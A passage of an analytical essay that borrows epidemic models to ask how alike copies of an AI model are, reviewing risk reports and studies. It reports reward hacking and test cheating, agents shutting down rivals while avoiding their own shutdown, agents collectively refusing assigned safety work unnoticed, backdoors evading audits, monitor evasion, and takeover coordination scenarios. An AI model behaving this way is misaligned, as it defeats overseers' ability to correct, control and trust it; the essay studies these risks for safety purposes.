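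Extreme variation in people's number of contacts can remove the epidemic threshold. Under Miller's formula for a random network, an epidemic is possible when the chance of transmission per contact exceeds E[n]/E[n² − n], where n is a person's number of contacts. In some heavy-tailed networks, the average of n is finite but the average of n² grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold falls to zero.

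For example, suppose the share of people with n contacts is proportional to n^(−2.5), up to some maximum. The average person has just under two contacts, almost regardless of the maximum. But the threshold is 15% if the maximum is 100 contacts, 1.3% if it is 10,000, and 0.13% if it is a million. Even with a low threshold, most outbreaks die out when transmission is weak, and those that survive mainly infect the best-connected people. Human contacts have a physical limit, since nobody can meet a million people in a week. The limit is much higher for a file or message that thousands of AI copies can read.

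### Measured superspreading

During the 2003 SARS epidemic, a woman returned to Toronto from Hong Kong, and her infection led to 128 cases in one hospital. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* suggests she may have been a superspreader. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated a k of 0.16 for SARS in Singapore. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008) concludes that the variation in infectiousness found for SARS is consistent with a low chance that any one introduction would start an epidemic.

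Early estimates for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, were similar. Endo and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, compared the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries. They estimated a k of about 0.1 (range 0.05–0.2) if R0 was 2.5, which means about 10% of cases caused 80% of transmission. With those values, the extinction equation gives a 14% chance that one imported case starts an epidemic and a 78% chance that ten imported cases do. Countries with similar numbers of infected travellers could therefore have very different outbreaks in the first months by chance alone.

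Later estimates of k range from 0.04 to 2.97 across the 28 studies reviewed in *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023), with 93% of estimates below 1. Part of this range reflects real differences in circumstances. *Quantitative clarification of key questions about COVID-19 epidemiology* (Bar-On, Sender and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of Tianjin, China, in which k rose from 0.14 to 0.77 after the government introduced control measures. Restrictions on gatherings remove the largest spreading events, so k describes a disease in a particular setting and may not carry over to another.

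Missing data also affect the estimates. A person with no recorded onward infections may have infected nobody, or investigators may have missed some infections. Taube and colleagues, in *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees*, found that leaving such people out of the calculation raised estimates of k about tenfold. The median for SARS rose to 0.87, and Ebola and influenza no longer showed unusually uneven spread. Leaving them all out is too strict, since many people infect nobody, but the size of the change shows how much the estimates depend on complete tracing.

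You can't tell from the value of k why spreading is uneven. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, distinguish superspreaders who have many contacts from those who are biologically very infectious. People with many contacts tend to catch the disease early, and health services can often identify them in advance. Highly infectious people don't necessarily catch it early, but they can infect even people they meet briefly, so limits on one-off contacts are especially effective against them. *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes*, a simulation study of SARS-CoV-2, varied the two separately and also concluded that their effects differ.

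If lasting differences in contacts were the only cause of uneven spreading, and followed a gamma distribution, k in the branching process could not be below 1, because people with very few contacts would rarely become cases. An estimate of 0.1 therefore points to something else as well, such as biological differences, crowded one-off events or a more extreme distribution of contacts. There is some evidence for biological differences. Rousse and colleagues cite a study in which 2% of people who tested positive carried 90% of the virus in their community, though they note that even these people can't infect more people than they meet.

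Transmission seems to have stayed uneven across variants. *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that studies in Japan and Europe generally found a k below 0.5 through the alpha, delta and omicron variants, though spread was somewhat more even during omicron.

### The direction of the error

The modeller's choice of "average" person can also affect whether a uniform model's estimates are too high or too low. The earlier result that varied susceptibility shrinks an epidemic assumes that average susceptibility is kept the same. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) points out that this result may fail if the modeller matches a different average.

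In the earlier two-type population, with susceptibilities of 1.8 and 0.2 and an R0 of 2.5, about 59% of people catch the disease, compared with 89% in a uniform model with the same average susceptibility. A modeller could instead match the average exposure people withstand before they catch the disease. That exposure is proportional to 1 divided by susceptibility, so the resistant half dominates the average. The matching uniform population has a susceptibility of only 0.36, which reduces R0 to 0.9, and the model predicts no epidemic.

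A model that leaves out variation can therefore overstate the final size when susceptibility varies, overstate the chance of an outbreak when infectiousness varies, and understate R0 when contacts vary. For AI copies, the corresponding differences are in how readily a copy takes up a bad behaviour, how persuasive its output is to other copies, and how many copies read that output. A forecaster who knows only that copies differ can't tell whether treating them as identical makes the estimate too high or too low.

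## What catastrophic-risk models assume about copies

People who estimate catastrophic AI risk seldom state what they assume about copies. More often, they multiply by the number of copies, or they test one model before release and apply the result to every copy that will run. Both methods depend on copies being alike, but in different respects. Millions of copies would have to be much more alike to cooperate in a takeover than to repeat the same mistake.

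### Three claims about likeness

Suppose a coding model tends to delete a failing test when its instructions mention a tight deadline. Every copy has that tendency. The claim of *shared dispositions* is that any two copies would act the same way in the same context, or with the same probabilities where the output is partly random. This follows almost directly from the copies having the same weights.

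*Uniform behaviour* is a stronger claim because it depends on the contexts that copies actually receive. Suppose copies tamper with tests only when a session mentions a deadline, and one session in a thousand does. The other 999 copies leave the tests alone, and someone who watched a single copy would probably never see the problem. Copies behave uniformly only if the tendency shows up across most of their work.

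*Joint action* is the strongest claim. A million copies could all delete failing tests, each to finish its own job, without helping one another. To act jointly, they would need a shared goal beyond their separate tasks and some way to coordinate. They could still do different things. For example, one might copy files while another distracted the security team.

### Counting copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He took his framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power a human-level AI would need. On his assumptions, training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could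 therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each.

Karnofsky estimates that this many copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number could reach billions.

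The headcount shows how much work the copies could do. Karnofsky's argument that they could defeat humanity also explicitly assumes that they would act together. He asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems "that coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and leaves why the systems would do so to later posts. The assumption also covers systems from different developers. Karnofsky considers the objection that rival companies' systems would hold each other in check, and replies that this wouldn't help if the systems were willing to coordinate against humans.

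The argument changes a good deal if only some copies rebel. One per cent of Karnofsky's copies would still outnumber the US armed forces, but the defenders could use the other 99% to search for the rebels. If those copies were equally capable and people could trust them, the rebels would have the larger numbers only if more than half of all copies joined. The headcount therefore supports Karnofsky's conclusion only if nearly all copies act together, or if the remaining copies would for some reason be of little use.

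He also describes a scenario that requires no action by the copies companies already run. If people ran very few human-level systems, one of them could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, earn money, recruit human allies and expand from there. The assumption that the copies would act together is easier to defend here, because the first copy could write the instructions for all the others.

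In the more recent *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million instances would then do as much work as 10 to 100 million people. He describes copies that can act independently on unrelated tasks, so the estimate depends only on their shared abilities and would hold even if they never communicated.

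### From tests to a whole deployment

Companies that publish risk reports can test a model in only a limited number of situations, and then have to judge how it will behave in millions of others. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes that judgement for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily itself and released to a small group of customers. It assesses separately whether the model would attempt something seriously harmful and whether the attempt would succeed.

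Anthropic does not assume uniform behaviour. It distinguishes two kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. A model with *coherent* misalignment acts like a single agent with broadly consistent bad goals. A model with *context-dependent* misalignment behaves badly on particular inputs but is safe on others. These are the ends of a spectrum, and Anthropic suggests placing a model on it by the share of possible inputs that produce misaligned computation. Two models could be at opposite ends even if each model's copies were perfectly identical to one another.

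Testing reveals more about the coherent kind. If bad goals influence most of what a model does, a tester is likely to find them. A model that misbehaves only in one rare situation can pass even a demanding test, because it is safe in nearly every situation the testers try. If testers examine 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in 10 million similar sessions. If the later sessions are of a different kind, the result sets no limit on failures.

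Anthropic's main answer is to include monitored real work in its assessment. Staff had already used the model widely, and the company thought this use probably included opportunities for every kind of harm it considered. It concluded, with moderate confidence, that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The main gap it identified was a change in how people used the model, such as a new scaffold (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools).

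One of Anthropic's exercises shows how such a gap could arise. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several contexts with the same external memory file. Copies of the model therefore behaved well or badly depending on their history. The audit failed to detect this, although auditors had succeeded in every earlier exercise. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour, and the company noted that its current internal use wouldn't have triggered it. Persistent memory is a fairly ordinary feature, though, so the trigger was not far-fetched.

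Even when monitoring finds bad behaviour, the average rate can hide how copies differ. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had been dishonest about breaking rules, or had tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two per million. The rate could be the same whether every completion carried the same tiny risk or a few unusual contexts carried a high one. Only in the second case could the company greatly reduce the problem by finding and removing those contexts.

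How much the similarity between copies matters also depends on the route to harm. Anthropic considered six routes, and its description of what each would require implies a different assumption about copies.

| Route to harm | What it would take | Likeness required |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Small failures at very high frequency | Uniform behaviour |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | A few well-chosen actions, coordinated across many contexts | Joint action |
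| Backdoors in code | Careful strategy, many attempts, or both | Uniform behaviour, unless one copy is skilled enough |
| Poisoned training data for a later model | More data than one session can produce | Several copies acting alike, unless one can alter a widely used prompt |
| Escape to an outside server | Several highly suspicious actions | None, since one copy could start it |
| Unmonitored copy on the company's own systems | One successful launch | None |

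For the last two routes, a typical copy's behaviour is a poor guide to the risk, which depends more on what the most dangerous copy does in the most dangerous context that any copy meets.

### One fix for every copy

A practical reason to treat copies as a single agent is that a company can apply what it learns about one copy to all the others. If it catches a copy sabotaging an experiment, it knows that every other copy has the same weights and could do the same in a similar context, whereas a bank that catches a dishonest employee learns little about the rest of its staff. The company can then look for similar actions, reverse their effects, block further ones and change the training of the next version.

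Anthropic's safety case uses this advantage. Anthropic expects that catching even a low percentage of attempts to undermine safety research would probably prevent major harm, because staff would then search for the rest and deal with most of them. It had not evaluated how well these follow-up investigations work.

A company can respond this way only if it catches an early attempt, and Anthropic argues that the company would have several chances. Anthropic treats the model's decisions at each good opportunity to attack as roughly independent, with the same probability p of attacking each time. The number of attacks over n opportunities then follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p is 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or about 37% when n is large. The remaining 63% is the chance of no attack or at least two.

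That 63%, however, includes a 37% chance that no attack happens. If any attack happens, a single one (58%) is more likely than several (42%). Anthropic's conclusion that a model which attacks once would probably attack again therefore needs a higher attack rate than its example uses. If the expected number of attacks is five instead of one, only about 3% of the cases with any attack have just one.

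Using the same probability for every opportunity also matters. The table below compares three deployments, each with 100 good opportunities and one expected attack.

| Chance of attack at each opportunity | No attack | Exactly one | Two or more | If any attack occurs, chance that there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at all of them | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 50% at one, about 0.5% at the others | 30% | 46% | 24% | 65% |
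| 100% at one, 0% at the others | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The bottom row shows an extreme form of context-dependent misalignment, in which one unusual situation always sets off an attack and nothing else does. A forecaster who knew only the average rate would expect a 26% chance of repeated attempts, when the actual chance is zero. Here, assuming that all opportunities are alike overstates how much warning the company will get, which makes the AI model look safer than it is.

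Anthropic's monitors might still catch a single attack, and the company believes they would detect most kinds of harmful action in an individual transcript. But repeated attempts give useful warning only if they are spread out over time. A trigger that reached many copies at once could set off all the attacks before anyone had responded to the first.

Anthropic still uses the argument from repeated attempts in its later work. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that part of the report's case has four steps: a harmful model would probably make several attempts, many would occur where monitors could see them, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then prevent serious harm. Anthropic had by then raised its estimate of catastrophic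 alignment risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Motives that change after release

A test before release measures the motives a model has at that point. Those motives could later change even if the weights don't, because copies pick up new material in their contexts and can pass it on. In May 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research reviewed how AI companies' reports deal with this possibility.

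Mallen found that most of the developers' documents don't address misalignment spreading during deployment. Those for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model, although OpenAI's had more relevant evidence than the other two. Meta's report on Muse Spark reached an overall judgement about loss of control but didn't mention misalignment spreading during deployment. Only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview discussed it.

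One copy of a model might take up an ambitious goal while working on an unusually ambitious task, then pass it to other copies through shared files or altered instructions. Mallen considers this kind of spread the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. It might require less skill than being hostile from the start, because a model that changes later has no hostility to hide during training and most of its testing.

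In the scenario, one copy first behaves differently from the rest, and copies end up acting together. A forecaster who assumed that copies act together from the start would expect tests to find the problem, while one who assumed that they stay independent would not expect the later coordination.

Anthropic's discussion of spread doesn't depend on copies keeping the same motives. Anthropic considers whether one copy might pass others unusual text that brings out misaligned behaviour, or complex plans for causing an incident. The available channels, such as shared code and internal messages, are mostly text that automated monitors or employees can read. Anthropic thought somebody would probably notice if a large piece of such material reached hundreds of copies over a few days. An early attempt might also reveal the problem without spreading far enough to cause harm.

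This argument is reasonable for long, strange messages that travel slowly, but weaker for short or ordinary-looking ones. Mallen raises the possibility that copies could pick up bad tendencies from text that looks harmless to a reader. The argument also depends on the monitors working. A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks trying to defeat them and found a strategy they almost never caught. Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview was unlikely to work out such attacks by itself, since it didn't know the monitors' weaknesses and couldn't practise against them.

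Mallen thought the analysis largely good but poorly connected to the rest of the report, and objected that none of the later sections referred to it, though Anthropic's assessment of targeted sabotage does cite the discussion of spread as a reason why coordination would be difficult. The criticism does apply to the section on the model's overall alignment, which discusses whether new uses might reveal hidden tendencies but not whether the tendencies themselves might change. Mallen recommended that this section cover the stability of the model's motives, instead of implicitly assuming that its motives at the start of deployment are representative of its later ones.

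Anthropic had already discussed spread before April, in a section with the same title in its February 2026 risk report. The company did not adopt Mallen's other recommendation, to treat spread as a separate route to harm. The eight routes in its August report are the earlier six plus undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

### Whether copies would share a goal

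Copies can have the same motive and still want different outcomes, just as every player in a chess tournament wants to win but each wants a different winner. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies this idea to models that care mainly about doing well in training and evaluation. Such a model might want a high score on its current task, in which case each copy wants a high score for itself and has no reason of its own to care about another copy's score.

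Copies could have exactly the same dispositions and behave uniformly, yet still fail to act together. According to Redwood Research, one score-seeking copy would readily report another if that improved its own score. A copy that wants only to finish today's task well also has little reason to sabotage research to help a model that will exist next year.

There is some evidence of copies working against each other. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's August report, describes several Mythos 5 agents that Anthropic had assigned to mathematics problems. Anthropic had accidentally put them in an environment where they shared files, tools and a limited number of calls to outside services. Some agents shut down others that were using the same resources, while trying to avoid being shut down themselves.

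The same summary describes agents that did act together. Anthropic had asked a group of them to look for training data that might cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others joined it in refusing the work. A human supervisor discovered this after three days, when progress was slower than expected. The agents in each group had identical weights, but the first group came into conflict and the second refused together. The difference seems to be that the first group shared a scarce resource they had to compete for, while the second shared a place to read one another's objections.

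Selfish copies could still cause a catastrophe. Redwood Research describes one way that requires the copies only to behave alike, not to cooperate. If every copy works hard only on the parts of a task that somebody can check, AI safety research could look thorough but be badly wrong. Copies that are easy to satisfy might also be easy to bribe, so a hostile person or another AI system could direct thousands of copies with no common goal by offering each what it wants. Very capable copies might eventually find that seizing control was the most reliable way for each to secure its own reward, and work together to do it.

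Copies might also cooperate without communicating. Suppose two copies face the same choice. Both would do better if they cooperated than if neither did, but each is tempted to defect. A copy might reason that the other has the same weights and is in the same position, so it will make the same decision, and either both will cooperate or neither will. Theories that recommend choosing on this basis are called acausal decision theories, because one copy's choice doesn't physically cause the other's.

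Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of rough research notes, suggests that developers might make models sceptical of such theories so that copies are less likely to cooperate in a takeover. It also suggests giving them indexical values, which refer to whoever holds them, such as "my task" or "my reward". The notes also give a reason to do the opposite. If a model did take over, being willing to reason in this way might lead it to cooperate with distant civilisations and treat people better as a result.

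The argument for silent cooperation also depends on how similar the copies' positions are. It is strong for two copies that receive the same message at the same time. A copy repairing payment software has much less reason to think its decision settles what a copy summarising medical notes will do.

Safeguard designers can reasonably assume that copies will act together, even if that is unlikely. Redwood Research recommends AI control methods, which aim to keep a model from causing harm even if it is hostile. Because these methods prepare for the worst case, early on they should also work against copies that are selfish or only occasionally dangerous.

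The same assumption is not cautious for forecasting. Anthropic expects coherent misalignment to be easier for testers to find but also to do more damage, partly because the copies could combine many small actions and wouldn't reliably check each other's work. A forecaster who treats all copies as one agent may therefore overestimate the harm a misaligned model would do and underestimate the chance that testing misses its misalignment.

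## What differs between copies with the same weights

Copies with the same weights can act differently even in the same context, because the weights fix only how likely each action is. If a coding agent has a 1% chance of deleting a failing test in some context, one copy may delete the test while another reports the failure. In a different context, the chance may be zero or 90%.

In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) describes a population of copies in which copy i draws its next action at random from a distribution π_θ(· | h_i), where θ is the weights and h_i is that copy's memory. Every copy has the same θ, so apart from chance, the copies can differ only in h_i. An operator can study such a distribution by running one prompt many times in fresh sessions, then changing part of the prompt and running it many times again. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for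 Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend this for validating models because a single answer is only one draw from the distribution.

### Where the differences come from

**Random sampling.** Two copies with exactly the same context can still answer differently, because the software usually picks each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. When the software always took the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27%.

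Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found two logged conversations from ordinary use in which the model Vicuna-13b received the same opening message, word for word. It refused in one and complied in the other. Users of that website could adjust how random the answers were, so chance may not fully explain the difference.

**Instructions and task.** The task can affect a copy's behavior far more than chance does. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks. On one task from another set, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the second set partly because it could see all the scoring code, though those tasks may also have been harder.

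Small changes within a task can have large effects too. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool that could both finish the job, and made the safe one return errors. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing the harmful tool. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised the score to 59.3%, although the tool did the same thing and came with the same warnings.

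A single instruction can also stop models from cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked models to write short programs to a specification, but included one test that contradicted the specification, so an honest program had to fail that test. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, while two Claude models never did. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models they tested cheated in any of 280 attempts. METR tried several wordings of an instruction not to cheat on o3, but the model still cheated in most runs. Ozer and Nti's sentence may have worked better because it resolved a contradiction in the task, whereas METR's instructions only prohibited a tempting shortcut.

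Obvious tests of a model may miss the contexts in which it misbehaves. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), every model refused when a user directly asked it to exceed a cap, but several exceeded the cap unasked when they had a target return to meet. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code presented as classroom material showed almost no misalignment on the usual test questions, but significant misalignment on some of those questions when the prompt had a similar classroom framing. Versions of GPT-4o with the same training showed no comparable increase.

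**Accumulated memory.** Copies that start with the same instructions also build up different histories. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a standard questionnaire about whether they prefer a small reward now or a larger one later. Telling the models they were under pressure raised measured impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, and 12.6-fold when they had already answered the questionnaire once. Ozer and Nti interpret this as a response to cues in the conversation. For instance, repeating the questions may suggest that the user wants different answers.

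Pressure can also build up without anyone mentioning it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes how an agent's options can narrow over a long task while the consequences of failure grow. The agent may then begin to reinterpret its safety rules, even though nobody has told it to break them. Two copies could therefore respond differently to the same message because of what happened earlier in their tasks.

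**Position among other agents.** A copy that coordinates others and a copy that takes orders read different messages, and how those messages reach a copy can matter as much as their content. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 400 questions after seeing wrong answers from a "jury" of other models. The model gave in about 78% of the time when the jury appeared as named peers, and about 98% of the time when the jury's answers appeared in the assistant's role, which normally contains the model's own replies.

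**Remaining budget.** Agents often have a limit on time, money or computation, and a copy near its limit has fewer options and less to lose. Sehwag and colleagues found that shortages of time and of resources each made models more likely to choose the harmful tool. Budget and position can also combine. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents acted as recruiters who sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that put their own tasks at risk.

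Some differences in context, however, have little effect. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, neither pressure nor a warning that a human auditor would check the work significantly affected cheating after correction for multiple tests. The same models had almost never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked them about hypothetical dilemmas, so the change from answering questions to doing a task seems to have mattered much more than the pressure.

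### Splitting the variation

Statisticians can separate the effect of context from the effect of luck with the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 if a copy fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(C) be the probability of failure in context C. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p(C)) + E[p(C)(1 − p(C))].

The first term on the right measures how much the probability of failure differs between contexts. The second term is the average variation due to sampling within a context. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same formula to test scores, with the test question as the context. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation further, separating the effect of changing the task from the effect of rewording it.

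The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in failures that comes from context. It is 0 if the risk of failure is the same in every context, and 1 if the context completely determines whether a copy fails.

If copies fail in 1% of runs on average, the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, however the risk is distributed. The table compares three possible distributions.

| Where the 1% comes from | Share due to context (ρ) | CV of risk across contexts | Chance that a failed run fails again in the same context | Chance that 20 runs in each of 50 contexts find no failure |
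|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every context fails 1% of the time | 0% | 0 | 1% | 0.004% |
| One context in 10 fails 10% of the time | 9% | 3 | 10% | 1% |
| One context in 100 always fails | 100% | 10 | 100% | 61% |

A company that ran each copy once, in a randomly chosen context, would see about one failure per hundred runs in all three cases. Rerunning copies in the contexts where they failed would quickly distinguish the first case from the last.

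The last column shows why many test runs can be misleading. A thousand runs will almost certainly reveal a 1% risk that is present in every context. But if the risk is all in one context in a hundred, a thousand runs split evenly across 50 contexts are worth no more than 50 runs, because running a safe context 20 times reveals nothing about the other contexts. There is a 61% chance that all 50 contexts are safe.

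Testers can run an AI model repeatedly from exactly the same starting point. This is impossible with people, who, as Wang notes, can't completely forget their earlier thoughts. Epidemiologists likewise can't return a person to the time before an exposure to see whether they would catch the disease again. Gomes and colleagues had to use the shape of the epidemic to infer how much susceptibility to COVID-19 varied, but a company can directly measure the corresponding variation in its own model.

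When failures are rare, ρ can be small even if risk varies widely between contexts, because ρ equals CV² × m/(1 − m), where m is the average failure rate. In the middle row of the table, 10% of contexts carry all the risk, but context accounts for only 9% of the variance. If risk varied between contexts as much as Gomes and colleagues estimated that susceptibility varies between people (a CV of about 1.5), ρ would be only about 2% at a 1% failure rate. The other 98% of the variance would be luck, even though some contexts would be several times as dangerous as others. The CV is therefore better for comparisons with epidemics, while ρ measures how well context predicts an individual failure.

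### Measuring the effect of context

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) compares what an observer can predict from knowing the model with what the observer can predict from knowing the particular copy. The study used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out.

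Smolin and Wilder had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per kind of question. They then asked the model for a probability five times from each piece, which gave 750 answers per model for each kind of question. Answers to the same case were more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning. The intraclass correlation was typically about 0.5, so roughly half of the variation in answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the copy had in its context.

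In a second test, the researchers collected three probability estimates and 13 decisions after each piece of reasoning. They used the estimates to predict the decisions and the decisions to predict the estimates. Responses from another copy that had reasoned separately about the same case usually improved the predictions, as one would expect if copies share many beliefs. Responses from the same copy generally improved them more, sometimes substantially.

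The copies in this experiment began with identical contexts, but random sampling produced different reasoning, which then became part of each copy's context and influenced its later answers. All the variation within a case is therefore luck when measured from the original question, but about half is context when measured from the end of the reasoning. Copies of a long-running agent with identical instructions may not stay alike, because an early random choice can send a copy in a direction that it keeps for the rest of the job.

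Smolin and Wilder measured beliefs about patients and games, not harmful behaviour, and an intraclass correlation of 0.5 may not carry over to rare failures. Angell and colleagues measured harm by using another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. They then estimated how likely each version was to produce a harmful answer.

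Some of these probabilities are far too small to measure by asking the model repeatedly. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then drew samples from the altered model. They weighted each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's probability of a harmful answer. Where they could check these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, the results generally agreed.

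Rewording a request often changed the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording, but a 19% chance with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A typical rewording would matter less, but the riskiest one can account for most of the average. If Phi-4's other 24 rewordings carried almost no risk, the average over all 25 would still be about 0.8%, close to the 1% in the earlier example.

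A company can use such estimates to forecast its worst case. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst risks in the other 70% fairly accurately. But the formula assumes that new requests come from the same distribution. They also tested only single questions to models that don't reason before answering, and agents with tools and long histories could be more or less sensitive to wording.

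A model's circumstances also include its users. Kireyev studied whether users of 15 models stop talking to a model after it refuses a request, by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For one version of GPT-4o, with the same weights throughout, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to include more risky conversations.

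This result concerns how users reacted, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o itself behaved differently with the two groups. It shows that a measured effect can depend on where copies run as well as on which model they run. This matters for risk estimates because some users are much more persistent than others. In one sample of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 41% of the third messages users sent after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model generate another answer, which often contained the content it had just refused to give.

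If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. If the context fully determines the answer, the user will get the same answer every time unless they change the context.

### Is context like susceptibility?

The nearest equivalent of a person's susceptibility is how likely a copy is to take up a bad behaviour given its current context. The main difference is that a copy's susceptibility can change as its context changes, while people in the epidemic formulas keep the same susceptibility from one exposure to the next.

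Ozer and Nti used a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people, which allows an unusually direct comparison between people and models. Psychologists treat impatience as a trait because people's scores stay fairly stable over a year. But adding one sentence changed the models' scores several-fold, and Ozer and Nti had planned to treat such instability as a sign of a temporary state.

Models may also be more sensitive than people to their surroundings. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models and people could use actions to get someone to believe something, in settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception. Across settings, GPT-5's pass rate had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for humans. But the human figure averages over many participants, so it doesn't show how consistent any one person was.

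How long risky contexts last can change how failures are spread across copies. Suppose a hundred copies each do one task a day for 30 days, and on any day one context in a hundred always causes a failure. There will be about 30 failures whether or not the contexts persist. If each copy keeps its context, the same copy fails every day and the other 99 never fail. If contexts are reassigned at random every night, about 26 different copies fail at least once.

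Removing the first copy that fails would prevent 29 of the 30 failures in the first case, but almost none in the second. Selective depletion in an epidemic also depends on differences between individuals that persist over time.

A reset normally clears a copy's context, so most differences between copies seem to last hours rather than years. In this respect, copies resemble people whose social activity changes from week to week. Tkachenko and colleagues found that such variation gives a population only temporary protection. But an operator may restore part of the context by starting a new copy every morning with the same instructions and tools and yesterday's memory file. If those made the old copy susceptible, each new copy given the same job will be just as susceptible, so the risk will persist through resets.

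Persistent memory and sessions that run for days make copies more like people in this respect. Anthropic's auditing exercise with the external memory file is an extreme case, because the difference between copies lasted longer than any single session.

A second difference, which longer memory doesn't remove, is that every message a copy reads becomes part of its context and can change how it responds to later messages. The epidemic formulas multiply a person's susceptibility by their exposure, which works because meeting one infectious person doesn't change how susceptible someone is to the next. The sentence about pressure had more than four times as much effect in an ongoing conversation as in a new one, so no single number could describe how susceptible those models were to it. A forecaster could still assign an average susceptibility to each kind of job, but would have to check that the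 average stayed stable as messages accumulated.

Operators can also change a copy's context far more easily than a doctor can change a patient's immune system. One sentence reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 86% to zero, and an operator could add such a sentence to every copy's instructions within minutes. Operators therefore partly choose how contexts vary, and a forecast that treats this variation as fixed could be out of date once the instructions change.

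Because these experiments varied contexts deliberately, they show how much context can matter, but not how often risky contexts arise in real use or how long they last. A company could find out by following the same jobs through a series of resets and measuring whether the jobs that went wrong one week were more likely to go wrong the next.

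## How shared weights make failures coincide

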